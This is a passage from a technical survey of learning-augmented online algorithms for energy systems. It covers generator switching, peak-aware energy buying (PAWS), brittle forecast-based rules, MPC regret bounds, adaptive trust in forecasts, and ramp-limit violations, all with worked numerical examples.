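Suppose λ = 0.5 and the machine runs for just over 50 hours, as forecast. The site pays $1,000 for 25 hours on the generator, $500 for 25 hours of grid power and the $1,000 peak charge. The total is $2,500, compared with an optimum of $2,000. If the machine instead breaks down just after the site switches to grid power, the site pays $1,000 for the generator and $1,000 for the peak charge, which is twice the $1,000 optimum.

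The robustness bound is reached only when the forecast is too high. If the forecast is too low, the site stays on the generator too long, but the generator never costs more than 1/β = 2 times as much as the grid. At λ = 0.25, a low forecast makes the site wait 200 hours before it switches. Its total cost is then at most 1.8 times the optimum, compared with 3 times when the forecast is too high.

### Why no deterministic rule does better

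Lee and colleagues proved that their rule is Pareto-optimal among deterministic algorithms, meaning that no other such algorithm can improve one of the two guarantees without worsening the other. Every deterministic algorithm for this problem amounts to choosing a switching point for each forecast. Switching earlier on a high forecast improves consistency, because the site wastes less on the generator when the forecast is right. But if demand stops right after the switch, the site has paid the peak charge after a shorter run, so the charge is larger relative to the optimal cost.

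A randomised version improves both guarantees in expectation. With β = 0.5 and λ = 1, its expected cost is at most 1.23 times the optimum, compared with 1.5 for the deterministic rule.

The guarantees also hold if the forecast changes during the month, because the switching point always stays between λ and 1/λ. When demand varies in size, Lee and colleagues divide it into layers of one unit each and run the rule on every layer. The proof does not cover generators with ramp limits.

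### Buying a fixed amount by a deadline

In the generator problem, demand has to be met at once. Some customers can choose when to buy. A bus depot, for example, needs a certain amount of energy in its batteries by morning, and any hour of the night will do. This is the buyer's version of one-way trading. Bibbens, Lechowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Peak-Aware One-Way Trading*, added a peak charge. The buyer must acquire one unit of energy over T rounds and pays

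Σ p_t · x_t + C · max x_t

where p_t is the price, x_t is the amount bought in round t and C is the peak charge for buying the whole unit in one round. All prices lie between L and U.

Suppose the unit is 1 MWh, T is 24 hours, prices lie between L = $20 and $200, and C is $480. Buying everything in one hour incurs a peak charge of $480. Spreading the purchase evenly reduces that charge to C/T = $20, the least any plan can pay. The energy itself costs at least $20, so no plan can cost less than L + C/T = $40.

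The best plan with hindsight buys equal amounts in every hour whose price is at or below a certain level. That level is the price at which the gaps between it and all the cheaper prices add up to C, and it also equals the plan's total cost. For example, suppose C is $480, the first 8 hours cost $40 and the other 16 cost $140. The level is $100, because 8 gaps of $60 add up to $480. Buying an eighth of a unit in each cheap hour costs $40 for energy and $60 for the peak, or $100 in total.

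### The water-level rule

A buyer who can't see the future doesn't know this level. Bibbens and colleagues' algorithm, PAWS, uses a fixed target level instead:

Φ = √(U · (L + C/T))

In each round, the algorithm buys (Φ − p_t)/C, or nothing if the price p_t is above Φ. It never buys more than (Φ − L)/C in one round, and near the deadline it starts buying early enough to stay within that cap.

This choice of Φ balances two risks. If PAWS finishes buying below the level, it has paid less than 2Φ in total, while the optimum may have been as low as L + C/T. If it still has energy to buy near the deadline, it may have to pay U, but then prices never fell far enough below Φ for any plan to cost less than Φ. In the example, Φ is $89. PAWS buys 0.82 of the unit in the cheap hours and the remaining 0.18 at $140 in the last two hours, for a total of $127 against the optimum of $100.

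Bibbens and colleagues proved that the best possible competitive ratio is of order √κ, where κ = U/(L + C/T). In the example, κ is 200/40 = 5, so √κ is about 2.24 before constants are included. With constants, the proved upper bound for PAWS is 2√κ, or about 4.5, and the proved lower bound for any algorithm is about 0.29√κ, or 0.65. This lower bound is uninformative here because no algorithm can cost less than the optimum, so the ratio is always at least 1.

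At these numbers, buying 1/24 of the unit every hour has a better guarantee than PAWS. Its worst case is when half the hours cost $20 and half cost $200. It then costs $130 against an optimum of $60, a ratio of 2.17. PAWS has the better guarantee only when prices vary more or the horizon is longer. With L = 0, U = $200 and C/T = $0.50, κ is 400. Buying evenly can then cost 100 times the optimum, while PAWS costs at most 40 times the optimum. In Bibbens and colleagues' tests on historical prices, buying evenly also had a better average than PAWS.

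ChatGPT models produced PAWS, the version with advice described below and the matching lower limits. Bibbens and colleagues checked the proofs.

### Adding advice without inheriting its peak

The advice here is a complete buying schedule, which an optimiser might compute from day-ahead prices. Bibbens and colleagues measure consistency against the cost of following that schedule, and robustness against the offline optimum. They prove that any algorithm that always costs at most 1 + ε times as much as the advice must sometimes cost at least κ/(12(1 + ε)) times as much as the optimum.

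The proof uses two days that are identical for the first half, with moderate prices and advice to buy everything before the halfway point. On the first day, prices then rise to U, so the advice was right, and an algorithm whose cost stays close to that of following the advice must have bought at least half the energy early. On the second day, prices fall to L, but the algorithm has already bought the same amount at the moderate price and can't return the energy or lower its peak.

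Blending works for convex costs in the dispatch problems above, but here a weighted average of the advice and the PAWS purchase in every round can cost far more than the optimum. If the advice is to buy everything in one hour, a half-and-half blend still buys half the energy in that hour and pays half of C. The smallest possible peak charge is C/T, so the blend's peak charge can be T/2 times the optimum's. When the peak charge is large relative to prices, the blend's robustness ratio therefore grows in proportion to T.

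PAWS-DA, the version for advice, avoids this in a way that depends on ε. For ε below 1, it follows the advice but never buys more than (U − L)/C in one round, and buys the rest later. In the example, the cap is 0.375 of the unit. The cap never makes good advice worse, because spreading out a purchase larger than the cap saves more on the peak charge than it can add in energy costs. For larger ε, PAWS-DA sets a budget of U/ε for following the advice, covering both energy and the peak charge, and follows the advice only while the cost stays within this budget. In each round it buys the larger of the water-level amount and the amount the budget allows, subject to a cap and the deadline.

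Suppose energy costs $200 in the first hour and $20 in every later hour. Good advice is to spread purchases evenly over the later hours, and bad advice is to buy everything in the first. The table gives each method's cost as a multiple of the optimum. In the last column, the horizon and C are both ten times as large, so κ is still 5.

| Method | Good advice, 24 hours | Bad advice, 24 hours | Bad advice, 240 hours |
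|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the advice | 1.0 | 17 | 125 |
| Half advice, half PAWS | 1.6 | 8.6 | 63 |
| PAWS-DA, ε below 1 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| PAWS-DA, ε = 2 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The budget limits the damage from bad advice to a fixed sum. With ε = 2 the budget is $100, so PAWS-DA buys only 0.15 of the unit in the expensive first hour. The proved limits are much looser than these results. PAWS-DA's robustness is at most 2κ when ε is below 1, and otherwise at most four times the larger of √κ and κ/ε. This limit is 10 in both of these cases.

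### When prices leave the assumed range

These guarantees require the buyer to know L, U and T in advance. In one-way trading without a peak charge, no algorithm has a finite competitive ratio if prices can take any value. Bibbens and colleagues proved that when L is zero, C is at most U and the deadline is unknown, every algorithm's ratio grows at least in proportion to T. A buyer who buys early may then see a long run of free power, while one who waits may find that the current round is the last and the price is U.

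A billing month has a known end, but a bus depot's deadline can move if a storm changes the morning timetable. Price limits are harder to know, and a distribution shift can break them without warning. In the earlier example of a day with 8 hours at $40 and 16 at $140, suppose the price in the last two hours jumps to $5,000. The optimum is still $100, since it buys only in the cheap hours. PAWS with U set at $200 has left 0.18 of the unit for the last two hours and pays $982, almost ten times the optimum, when the proved limit was 4.5 times. Every further rise in the price adds to the bill.

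Setting U at $5,000 from the start prevents this but is expensive on ordinary days. The target level rises to $447, and because $40 is far below that, PAWS buys 85% of the energy in the first hour.

| Value of U given to PAWS | Cost with no spike | Cost with the last two hours at $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $127 | $982 |
| $5,000 | $447 | $447 |

An operator therefore has to decide how rare a price must be to be left out of the guarantee. Bibbens and colleagues' tests set U at the 99th percentile of past prices and let actual prices exceed it. Zhao and colleagues note a separate problem with negative prices. A competitive ratio needs an optimum above zero, and a buyer who is paid to take power may not have one.

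The rule by Lee and colleagues is much less exposed to price shifts because the site's own generator limits its energy costs. The rule needs no deadline or forecast of the highest price, and its robustness never exceeds 1 + 1/λ, however low the grid price falls. The proof assumes that grid power never costs more than power from the generator. If a price spike breaks that assumption, the site can run its generator, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

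### Brittle guarantees

As mentioned in Section 1, one-way trading algorithms can do badly when the forecast is only slightly off. Elenter, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Brittleness in Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, studied a seller with a forecast of the highest price. They proved that every Pareto-optimal algorithm is brittle, meaning that an arbitrarily small forecast error can push the result all the way to the robustness bound.

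A battery owner sells one full charge per day at a single price, and prices lie between $20 and $200. Without a forecast, the best rule is to accept the first price of at least √(20 × 200) ≈ $63, which earns at least 1/3.16 of the day's highest price. *Pareto-Optimal Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Conversion Problems* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives a Pareto-optimal rule for using a forecast of the highest price. With consistency 2 and robustness 5, this rule accepts the first price of at least $100 whenever the forecast is $100 or more.

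Suppose the forecast peak is $100 and the price reaches $99 in the evening. The owner holds out for $100, prices fall overnight, and the battery's energy sells for $20. The ratio of the peak price to the sale price is 4.95, while an owner who ignores forecasts is guaranteed a ratio of at most 3.16. This case is realistic because electricity prices often peak in the evening and then fall.

If the owner can sell the charge in parts, a robustness of 5 allows a consistency of about 1.05, but any strategy that achieves this is brittle. To get that close to the optimum when the forecast is right, the owner must keep as much energy as possible for the forecast peak and sell only enough before it to stay within the robustness limit. If prices stop rising one cent short of the forecast, the owner ends up exactly at that limit, and the optimum earns five times as much. If the owner had ignored the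 forecast, the optimum would have earned at most about 2.1 times as much.

Some energy problems do not have this cliff. In the generator example with λ = 0.25, a forecast of 51 hours when the true figure is 49 makes the site switch early and pay $2,230 instead of $1,960, a ratio of 1.14. The two sources cost almost the same near the break-even point, so picking the wrong one adds little cost. The ratio reaches 3 only if the forecast is more than 50 hours and demand stops at 12.5.

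PAWS-DA avoids the cliff because Bibbens and colleagues define consistency relative to the cost of the forecast-based schedule. If every hourly price in the forecast is within $2 of the true one, buying one unit of energy on a schedule optimised for the forecast costs at most $4 more than the optimum. With ε below 1, PAWS-DA never costs more than the schedule, so it also costs at most $4 more than the optimum. RobustML's limit on cost relative to its policy works the same way.

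### Repairs for brittle rules

Elenter and colleagues let the user set a performance profile, a list of the worst acceptable ratios for different ranges of the true highest price. Their algorithm checks whether any trading plan can satisfy the profile and, if so, produces one. If the profile is too strict, the user can relax all its limits by the same factor. A battery owner could ask for a stronger guarantee when the highest price is below the forecast than when it is above. But the resulting plan no longer has the best possible consistency (its ratio when the forecast is perfect).

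Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, add random noise to the forecast before using it, so an adversary can no longer place the true peak where the algorithm narrowly misses it. Performance then declines gradually as the forecast error grows, but only on average, and consistency gets worse.

For a battery sold at a single price, a simpler repair keeps consistency at 2 and robustness at 5. *Pareto-Optimality, Smoothness, and Stochasticity in Learning-Augmented One-Max-Search* (Benomar, Croissant and colleagues, 2025) traces the brittleness to a jump in the rule by Sun and colleagues. The lowest acceptable price is about $62.50 for forecasts just below $100, but $100 for a forecast of $100. Under the new rule, it rises steadily from $40 at a forecast of $40 to $100 at a forecast of $200. With a forecast of $100, the owner now accepts $62.50 or more,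 and so still sells if the price peaks at $99. Benomar and colleagues proved that, at these settings, no deterministic Pareto-optimal rule can offer a guarantee that declines more slowly as the forecast's relative error grows.

Decision-theoretic methods judge a rule over a range of values around the forecast, weighting some values more than others. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) applies them to ski rental and to selling at a single price.

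### Designs tuned to the forecast received

Consistency and robustness are worst cases over every forecast the algorithm might receive, so better guarantees may be possible once a particular forecast has arrived. Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, call an algorithm strongly optimal if it is Pareto-optimal both overall and for each forecast. Their general method first finds the best consistency available for the forecast within a robustness limit that the user chooses, then picks the most robust rule that achieves that consistency.

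In ski rental, the standard rule with λ at one half waits until day 200 to buy $100 skis if the forecast is for a short season. Li and colleagues showed that buying on day 100 is just as good when the forecast is right and costs at most twice the optimum when it is wrong. Similarly, the generator rule improves if the site switches at the ordinary 50 hours on a low forecast instead of waiting 200. The cost is still optimal when the low forecast is correct, and the worst case after a low forecast falls from 1.8 to 1.5 times the optimum. This doesn't contradict the Pareto-optimality proved by Lee and colleagues, because the overall robustness of 3 comes from forecasts that are too high.

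When a rule is tuned to a forecast, a tiny forecast error can again cause a large loss. For some forecasts of the highest price, Li and colleagues' basic rule sets the lowest acceptable price at the forecast itself. If the forecast is $50 and the peak is $49.99, the battery may sell for $20. Their second rule lets the owner choose an error tolerance. With a tolerance of $2 and λ = 0.5, the owner accepts $48 or more. If the true peak is within $2 of the forecast, the ratio is at most 52/48, or about 1.08. For any error, it is at most 4.2.

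Choosing one buying day or one selling price is a much smaller problem than running a plant for a month. Li and colleagues expect repeated decisions to be harder and to need extra assumptions, including that the controller's actions barely affect later forecasts. For general switching-cost problems like those RobustML addresses, nobody had yet found an algorithm that is Pareto-optimal even in the ordinary sense.

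## Proofs for controllers that learn how far to trust a forecast

In the methods covered so far, the designer fixes the trust parameter in advance. That suits a single decision, such as when to buy skis. But a battery controller that acts every hour can compare hundreds of past forecasts with what happened and adjust the parameter as it runs.

These controllers often manage a quantity that depends on earlier decisions, such as a battery's charge, a building's temperature or a grid's frequency. Theorists call this quantity the state.

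### Why errors about the distant future matter less

Suppose a connected microgrid has a battery that its operator wants to keep about half full. Let x_t be the energy in the battery above or below that level at hour t, u_t the change the controller makes to its planned purchase from the grid, and w_t the unplanned surplus from sun or low demand. Then

x_(t+1) = x_t + u_t + w_t

and the cost of each hour is x_t² + u_t². Problems with a linear system and quadratic costs, known as linear quadratic control, have exact solutions. Over a long run, the cheapest choice here is

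u_t = −0.618 · (x_t + w_t + 0.382·w_(t+1) + 0.382²·w_(t+2) + …)

Each further hour counts 0.382 times as much as the one before, because the controller will have other chances to deal with a distant surplus. The same discount applies to forecast errors. In this example, the extra cost of acting on wrong forecasts is the sum, over all hours, of the square of each hour's discounted total error. The table shows the extra cost of a single 10 kWh error if the controller corrects it an hour later.

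| The error concerns | Change in this hour's purchase | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| this hour | 6.2 kWh | 100 |
| 1 hour ahead | 2.4 kWh | 14.6 |
| 2 hours ahead | 0.9 kWh | 2.1 |
| 3 hours ahead | 0.3 kWh | 0.3 |

Forecast errors in the same direction still add up. If every forecast is 10 kWh too high, the extra cost is about 262 per hour, compared with 117 for independent errors of the same size. A controller that ignored forecasts and assumed no surplus would also cost an extra 117 per hour if the true surplus were +10 or −10 kWh at random. A consistently biased forecast can therefore be much worse than using no forecast.

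### Bounding MPC's loss

A perturbation bound limits how much the best decision can change when the forecast or the current state changes. The bound decays exponentially if it shrinks by a constant factor with each additional time step between the change and the decision. *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses exponentially decaying bounds to limit MPC's extra cost over the offline optimum.

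1. They establish the perturbation bound for the system in question.
2. They use it to limit the per-step error, the distance between MPC's decision and the one that a controller with perfect foresight would make from the same state.
3. They show that these errors don't build up, because the effect of a past mistake on the state also fades.

Let S_j be the sum of squared errors in all forecasts made j steps ahead, r the decay factor, k the number of steps MPC plans ahead and T the length of the run. For linear systems, the extra cost is then at most of order √(T·E) + E, where

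E = Σ (j = 0 to k − 1) r^j · S_j + r^(2k) · T

The last term is the loss from not looking beyond k steps, and it shrinks quickly as k grows. Zhang, Li and Li (2021), in *On the Regret Analysis of Online LQR Control with Predictions*, found in simulation that a longer window helps little once forecast noise is large. *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports the same pattern for the per-step error, which fell exponentially as the window grew under perfect forecasts but levelled off above zero under wrong ones.

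*The Power of Predictions in Online Control* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) gave the first guarantees for MPC over a finite run in linear quadratic control, but only for systems whose parameters never change. Lin, Hu and colleagues allow the system to vary and the surplus forecast to be wrong by any amount. Their guarantees still require errors about the system itself, such as how fast a building loses heat, to be small, because a controller with a bad enough model may not keep the system stable.

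Limits on the state or the controls weaken the result. It then holds only if the forecast errors are small and MPC's target end states are close to the optimal path, which is normally unknown. Lin, Hu and colleagues also note that their theorem for this case bounds cost but does not show that MPC can always find a plan within the limits.

A forecast error about a distant hour can affect the current decision as much as an error about a near one when the controller has no later chance to correct it. Suppose an isolated microgrid with no generator must make its battery last the ten hours until sunrise, and spreads the cuts in demand evenly over those hours. If it underestimates demand in the tenth hour by 10 kWh, it cuts 1 kWh too little in the first hour. Underestimating demand in the second hour by 10 kWh has the same effect.

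### How Learning-Augmented Control works

The limit on MPC's loss keeps growing as forecasts get worse. *Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) adds a way to stop following them. The controller has a learned forecast and a nominal one, which is a simple default such as the seasonal average, or zero surplus in the battery example. A weight λ between 0 and 1 mixes the two, and here a larger λ means more trust in the learned forecast. At each step t, the controller does the following:

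1. It takes both forecasts for the next k steps.
2. It blends them into λ_t × the learned forecast + (1 − λ_t) × the nominal forecast.
3. It runs MPC on the blend and carries out the first decision.
4. It looks back at the forecasts made k steps ago, whose true values it has now seen, and works out the errors of both.
5. It moves λ in the direction that would have reduced the blend's error, and keeps the result between 0 and 1.

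The last step is gradient descent on the squared error of the blend, with errors further ahead counting less. Suppose k is 1 and the learned forecast was 4 kWh too low, while the nominal one was 2 kWh too high. With λ at 0.5, the blend was 1 kWh too low. The gradient is 2 × 1 × (4 + 2) = 12, so a step size of 0.01 lowers λ to 0.38, closer to the one third that would have been best for that hour.

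Because the controller has to wait k steps to score a forecast, each update starts from the weight it used k steps earlier. With k = 5, the weights for steps 0, 5, 10 and so on form one chain of updates, and those for steps 1, 6, 11 and so on form another. The controller therefore cycles through five separate learning processes.

RobustML requires the current demand before it acts. Li's controller instead uses a forecast that covers the current step, and receives the true value one step later. It also blends forecasts rather than decisions, as BdInterp does, so MPC still solves for a complete plan.

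### The competitive-ratio bound

Li proved that the controller's cost is at most (1 + √ζ)² times the offline optimum, where

ζ = (3C² + 2) · ℓ / J* × [ γ²·ρ(k)²·T + ϖ + 4C²γ²·√(Tk + k²) ]

J* is the optimal cost, and ℓ measures how sharply the cost functions curve. ρ(j) limits how much an error j steps ahead can affect the decision, and C limits the sum of those effects. γ is the width of the set of values that the uncertain quantity can take. The three terms in the brackets are separate sources of loss:

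- γ²·ρ(k)²·T is the cost of planning only k steps ahead.
- ϖ is the combined error of the two forecasts when blended with the best fixed weight.
- 4C²γ²·√(Tk + k²) is the cost of learning that weight from delayed feedback.

If the optimal cost grows in proportion to T and k grows slowly with T, the learning cost becomes negligible over a long enough run, and the ratio approaches 1 when forecasts are perfect. The ratio stays bounded even when forecasts are terrible, because ϖ never exceeds the nominal forecast's own error, but the bound is weaker when the nominal forecast is worse.

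The constants are large, however. For a year of hourly decisions in the battery example, with k = 5, random surpluses of +10 or −10 kWh and a perfect learned forecast, the bound allows about 89 times the optimal cost, almost all of it from the learning term. Ignoring forecasts costs only about 3.6 times the optimum. Since ζ falls roughly as 1/√T, the bound would drop below 3.6 only after some 7,700 years. The bound shows how the loss scales with run length and error size, but it is too loose for an operator to use as a limit on the bill.

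### Working out the combined error

Let a be the learned forecast's total squared error and b the nominal forecast's. Li's general theorem uses ϖ = ab/(a + b). If a = 100 and b = 4, then ϖ = 400/104 ≈ 3.85, and the best weight on the learned forecast is 4/104, about 0.04. Giving the much worse forecast this small weight still lowers the squared error slightly, from 4 to about 3.85, because unrelated errors partly cancel.

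The formula is exact only when the two sets of errors are orthogonal, meaning their products sum to zero over the run. If both forecasts make identical errors with a = b = 4, blending can't help and the true combined error is 4, while the formula gives 2. The formula is never too low by more than this factor of two, because the true value never exceeds the smaller of a and b, and ab/(a + b) is at least half of that. The theorem therefore holds once the term is doubled. The true value can also be much lower than the formula gives. If the learned forecast is always 10 kWh too low and the nominal one 2 kWh too high, giving the learned forecast a weight of one sixth cancels the errors.

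For linear quadratic systems, Li uses the exact least-squares formula, (ab − c²)/(a + b − 2c), where c is the sum of the products of the errors. This formula lets λ take any value, but Li's controller keeps λ between 0 and 1, so the upper bound for linear systems needs a small correction. When the best weight falls outside that range, ϖ should be the smaller of a and b. For example, suppose the true surplus is always 2 kWh and the learned forecast is always a shortage of 8 kWh. The error is 10 kWh when the controller follows the forecast and 2 kWh when it ignores it, so for one hour a = 100, b = 4 and c = 20, and the formula gives zero. Reaching zero needs a weight of −0.25, which reverses the forecast's sign. With λ between 0 and 1, the best the controller can do is ignore the forecast, for a squared error of 4.

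### Self-tuning and separate trust for each source

Li's method builds on the self-tuning controller in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021). Self-tuning also mixes a forecast-based decision with one that assumes no disturbance, but it chooses the weight λ by follow-the-leader, using whichever value would have been best over all the steps so far. It works for linear systems that don't change over time. Its competitive ratio has one part that levels off however large the forecast error becomes, and another that grows with how much the disturbances and forecasts vary over the run. Li's bound removes the second part, which makes the 2021 guarantee weakest in changeable conditions, when an operator would most want it.

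A single weight works poorly when some forecasts are good and others bad. In *Disentangling Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted ML Predictions*, Li, Liu and Yue (2024) present DISC, a method that gives each source of disturbance its own weight. Suppose a microgrid's learned solar forecast is perfect, its learned wind forecast has a squared error of 100, and the nominal forecast has a squared error of 4 for each. If the errors are unrelated, the best single weight on the learned forecasts is 0.07. It leaves a combined squared error of 7.4, compared with 8 from using the nominal forecasts alone and 3.85 from using separate weights.

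Li, Liu and Yue also proved that a fixed weight is not enough. If a controller with a fixed λ approaches the optimum when forecasts are perfect, its worst-case ratio grows without limit as the run gets longer. In DISC's bound, each source contributes a term proportional to

error / (T/k + error)

up to constants, which can't exceed 1 however bad that source's forecast is. There is no such cap on errors in the controller's estimate of how the sources combine. For example, if it misjudges how strongly solar power at one point affects voltage at another, the bound grows with the average squared error of that estimate, and lowering the trust weights doesn't remove this term.

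| Method | Trust weights | Systems covered | What can weaken the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-tuning | one, from the whole history | fixed linear, quadratic costs | changeable disturbances and forecasts |
| DISC | one per source | fixed linear, quadratic costs | trust that never settles, errors in how sources combine |
| Learning-Augmented Control | one, updated after k steps | nonlinear, with limits | values outside the assumed set, no safe region |

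### What the proofs assume about the grid

The proofs assume that every true value lies in a known, bounded set, which an operator has to choose in advance. If Texas planners had allowed for 20% more demand than the forecast made before the winter of 2021, Winter Storm Uri would still have pushed demand outside the set. A wider set is safer, but the learning term grows with the square of γ, so doubling the width quadruples that term.

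**A safe region exists for the whole set.** Li requires that from any allowed state, some decision keeps the system within its limits. Li also assumes that a decision that is safe for one value in the set is safe for all of them, and the proof that MPC always finds a plan depends on this assumption. An ordinary battery limit violates it. If a 100 kWh battery holds 90 kWh, leaving the grid purchase unchanged is safe when the surplus is 5 kWh but not when it is 15 kWh. An engineer can satisfy the assumption by adding a margin. If the surplus is always between −10 and +10 kWh, the controller can accept only purchases that would leave the battery between 10 and 90 kWh if the surplus were zero. This keeps the battery within its limits for any value of λ, much as a separate safety filter would.

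One limitation Li names is the assumption that the controller sees past values exactly. This assumption fails during blackouts, when meters don't show how much power people wanted. Suppose the learned forecast is 100 MW and people want 100 MW, but the operator can deliver only 80. The controller would record a 20 MW error in a correct forecast and then trust it less. Solar farms that the operator has turned down cause the same problem, since nobody directly measures what they could have produced.

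The theorem requires smooth limits and smooth, convex costs. This excludes the turbine plant that RobustML was designed for, whose costs are nonconvex. It also excludes on/off decisions and the dispatch formula in Section 1, whose ramp cost α·|x_t − x_(t−1)| has a kink where output doesn't change.

### Does the lower bound cover every policy?

Li also gives a lower bound for linear quadratic control, stated for any policy, and concludes that the method is optimal up to constant factors. But the proof covers only controllers that blend the two forecasts with one fixed λ. It starts from a formula for the extra cost of such a controller and then finds the best λ.

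Suppose the surplus in the battery example alternates between +10 and −10 kWh, the learned forecast is always 5 kWh too high, and the controller looks only at the current hour. Per hour, a is 25 and b is 100, so the best blend has λ = 0.8 and a combined error of 20. A controller that subtracts the previous hour's error has no error after the first hour, so on this forecast it does far better than the stated bound allows. A lower bound for all policies might still hold if an adversary could choose the forecast after seeing the rule, but that would need a different proof.

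The proof has a gap even for fixed blends. It assumes that larger forecast errors always cost more, but errors for different hours can cancel. If the forecast is 3.8 kWh too high for this hour and 10 kWh too low for the next, the discounted sum of the errors is zero and the controller makes the right decision. The matching upper and lower bounds therefore don't establish that the method is optimal.

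Both examples fit a wider point in *Maximizing the Value of Predictions in Control* (2025). Lin, Yeh and colleagues argue there that a forecast's value depends on how the forecast is related to the disturbance as well as on the size of its error. They measure this value as the cost saved by using the forecast in the best way instead of ignoring it.

### How fast trust reacts to an abrupt shift

Li's theorem compares the controller with the best single weight for the whole run, which is a weak standard after an abrupt shift. If the learned forecast is perfect for half the year and has a squared error of 100 per hour for the other half, while the nominal error is always 4, the same arithmetic as for the solar and wind forecasts gives a best fixed weight of 0.07. A controller that matched this weight would gain almost nothing from six months of perfect forecasts.

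The step size that gives the theorem's learning term is also small, so each update can move λ by at most 1/(2√(T/k + 1)). For hourly decisions over a year with a 24-hour window, that limit is 0.026. Each chain makes one update a day, so going from full trust to none takes at least 39 days. Winter Storm Elliott lasted two or three days. The controller also scores a forecast only after all 24 of its hours have passed. It scores forecasts made just before the shift sooner, but the shift affects only their more distant hours, which count least.

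An operator can choose a larger step size. In Li's simulations, which used a step size of 0.05, trust fell almost to zero soon after the forecasts went bad. But if the step size doesn't shrink for longer runs, the proved bound on the loss from learning grows in proportion to T, so the guarantee no longer approaches the optimum over a long run.

Follow-the-leader, the method self-tuning uses, can lower the weight on a forecast much faster than it restores it. Suppose the nominal forecast has a squared error of 4 every hour, and its errors are unrelated to those of the learned forecast. If the learned forecast is perfect for 100 hours and then has a squared error of 100 every hour, λ falls below one half within five hours. If the 100 bad hours come first and the forecast is perfect afterward, λ takes another 2,400 hours, or 100 days, to climb back to one half, because the old errors stay in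 the total.

Lin, Preiss and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of recovery in *Online Adaptive Policy Selection in Time-Varying Systems*. Their method, GAPS, adjusts the weight on forecasts at every step by gradient descent on the cost itself, and can give each look-ahead step its own weight. In a simulation where forecast noise fell 100-fold after step 100, self-tuning lowered the weight faster at the start, but GAPS raised it faster once the forecasts improved and had lower costs towards the end.

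GAPS also has a guarantee better suited to shifts. When the costs are convex in the weights, its extra cost over the best fixed weights is at most of order √T on every stretch of the run. The proof assumes that every allowed setting of the weights keeps the system stable. For a year of hourly decisions, √T is about 94, so even before constants the guarantee allows the equivalent of 94 hours of typical extra cost on any stretch, which is longer than a two-day storm.

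## Whether guarantees on cost also protect physical limits

GAPS, RobustML and PAWS all limit how much a controller can lose in cost. In such proofs, the designer either assumes that every available decision respects line ratings, generator capacities and the duty to meet demand, or adds a penalty to the cost for violations. The running cost of Christianson and colleagues' turbine plant includes penalties for exceeding a turbine's capacity or failing to match supply with demand. Pramita and O'Sullivan also put a price per MWh on unserved energy, or unmet demand. A bound on such a cost limits the total of fuel, ramping and penalties, and a controller can meet it with any mixture of the three.

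### What a threefold bound allows

Suppose a baseline costs $100,000 a day and serves every customer. A wrapper guarantees a cost of at most three times the baseline's, or $300,000, including $10,000 for each MWh of unserved energy. If the protected controller also spends $100,000 on fuel and ramping, it can leave up to 20 MWh unserved and still meet the guarantee. At an average cost of $50 per MWh, the baseline supplies 2,000 MWh a day, so 20 MWh is 1% of demand, equivalent to a blackout of about 14 minutes for everyone.

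Raising the penalty to $100,000 per MWh lowers the allowed unserved energy to 2 MWh. This works only because the baseline meets all demand. If the baseline leaves 5 MWh unserved, a threefold bound allows the controller to leave at least 15 MWh unserved, however high the penalty.

A cost bound can rule out violations completely only if the penalty for a violation is infinite, the baseline never breaks a limit, and the controller knows the current demand and can move to the baseline's dispatch at any step. The bound is then finite, and any violation would cost an infinite amount, so no violation can happen. Ramp limits break the last condition because they can prevent the controller from reaching the baseline's dispatch in one step.

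### When the other plan is out of reach

In symbols, a generator's ramp limit is

|g(t) − g(t−1)| ≤ R · Δt

where g is its output, R its maximum ramp rate and Δt the length of the step. *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (2026) uses low rates for nuclear and coal plants, moderate ones for combined-cycle gas plants and high ones for gas peakers, which run mainly at times of high demand. A unit that can move 3 MW a minute needs over half an hour to move 100 MW. RobustML's proof charges for that movement, at most D per switch, but lets it happen at once.

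In the seven-hour microgrid run, RobustML is following the greedy baseline at 60 kW when net load rises to 100 kW in hour 7. The 30 kW ramp limit from Section 1 lets the generator reach only 90 kW, so 10 kWh of demand goes unserved. The policy held the generator at 100 kW all day, which was wasteful but would have met all the demand.

At $10 per kWh of unserved energy, as in the example above, RobustML's bill rises from $128 to $224.50. This is still well below the $322 that the theorem would allow relative to the policy's cost, even though the theorem no longer applies.

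### The price of keeping part of the saving

In a Caltech bachelor's thesis, *Enforcing Constraints in Learning-Augmented Online Optimization*, Chen (2024) studied this problem with hard ramp limits. The controller blends an advised plan with a baseline that always stays within the generators' capacities. Blending suits ramp limits because a blend in fixed proportions meets them whenever both plans do.

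The thesis has an example with three 10 MW generators that can each change output by 2 MW per step. Running costs per MW are $1, $1 and $5. Demand jumps from 24 MW to 30 MW.

| Plan | Outputs at 24 MW of demand | Cost per step | Most it can supply next step | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8, 8, 8 | $56 | 30 MW | 0 |
| Advice | 10, 10, 4 | $40 | 26 MW | 4 MW |
| Half of each | 9, 9, 6 | $48 | 28 MW | 2 MW |

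The advice saves $16 per step by running the two cheap generators at full output, which leaves only the expensive one able to ramp up. Any dispatch that captures half of this saving has to keep the expensive generator at 6 MW or less, so it will be at least 2 MW short after the jump. The same holds for any share α. If a controller is sure to keep a share α of the advice's saving when the advice respects the limits, it can be forced to incur at least a share α of the advice's violations when the advice doesn't. No switching rule avoids this, because the controller gives up the ability to ramp before it has seen the advice fail.

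If a controller can ramp slightly faster than the two plans require, it can shift its blend towards the baseline by a fixed amount at every step. At one percentage point per step, a controller with 25% weight on the advice returns to the baseline in 25 steps. Long, growing violations by the advice then do little harm, but short ones are still harmful. Chen's calculations of how much violation remains rest on an unproved conjecture that the worst case is demand rising and falling as fast as possible.

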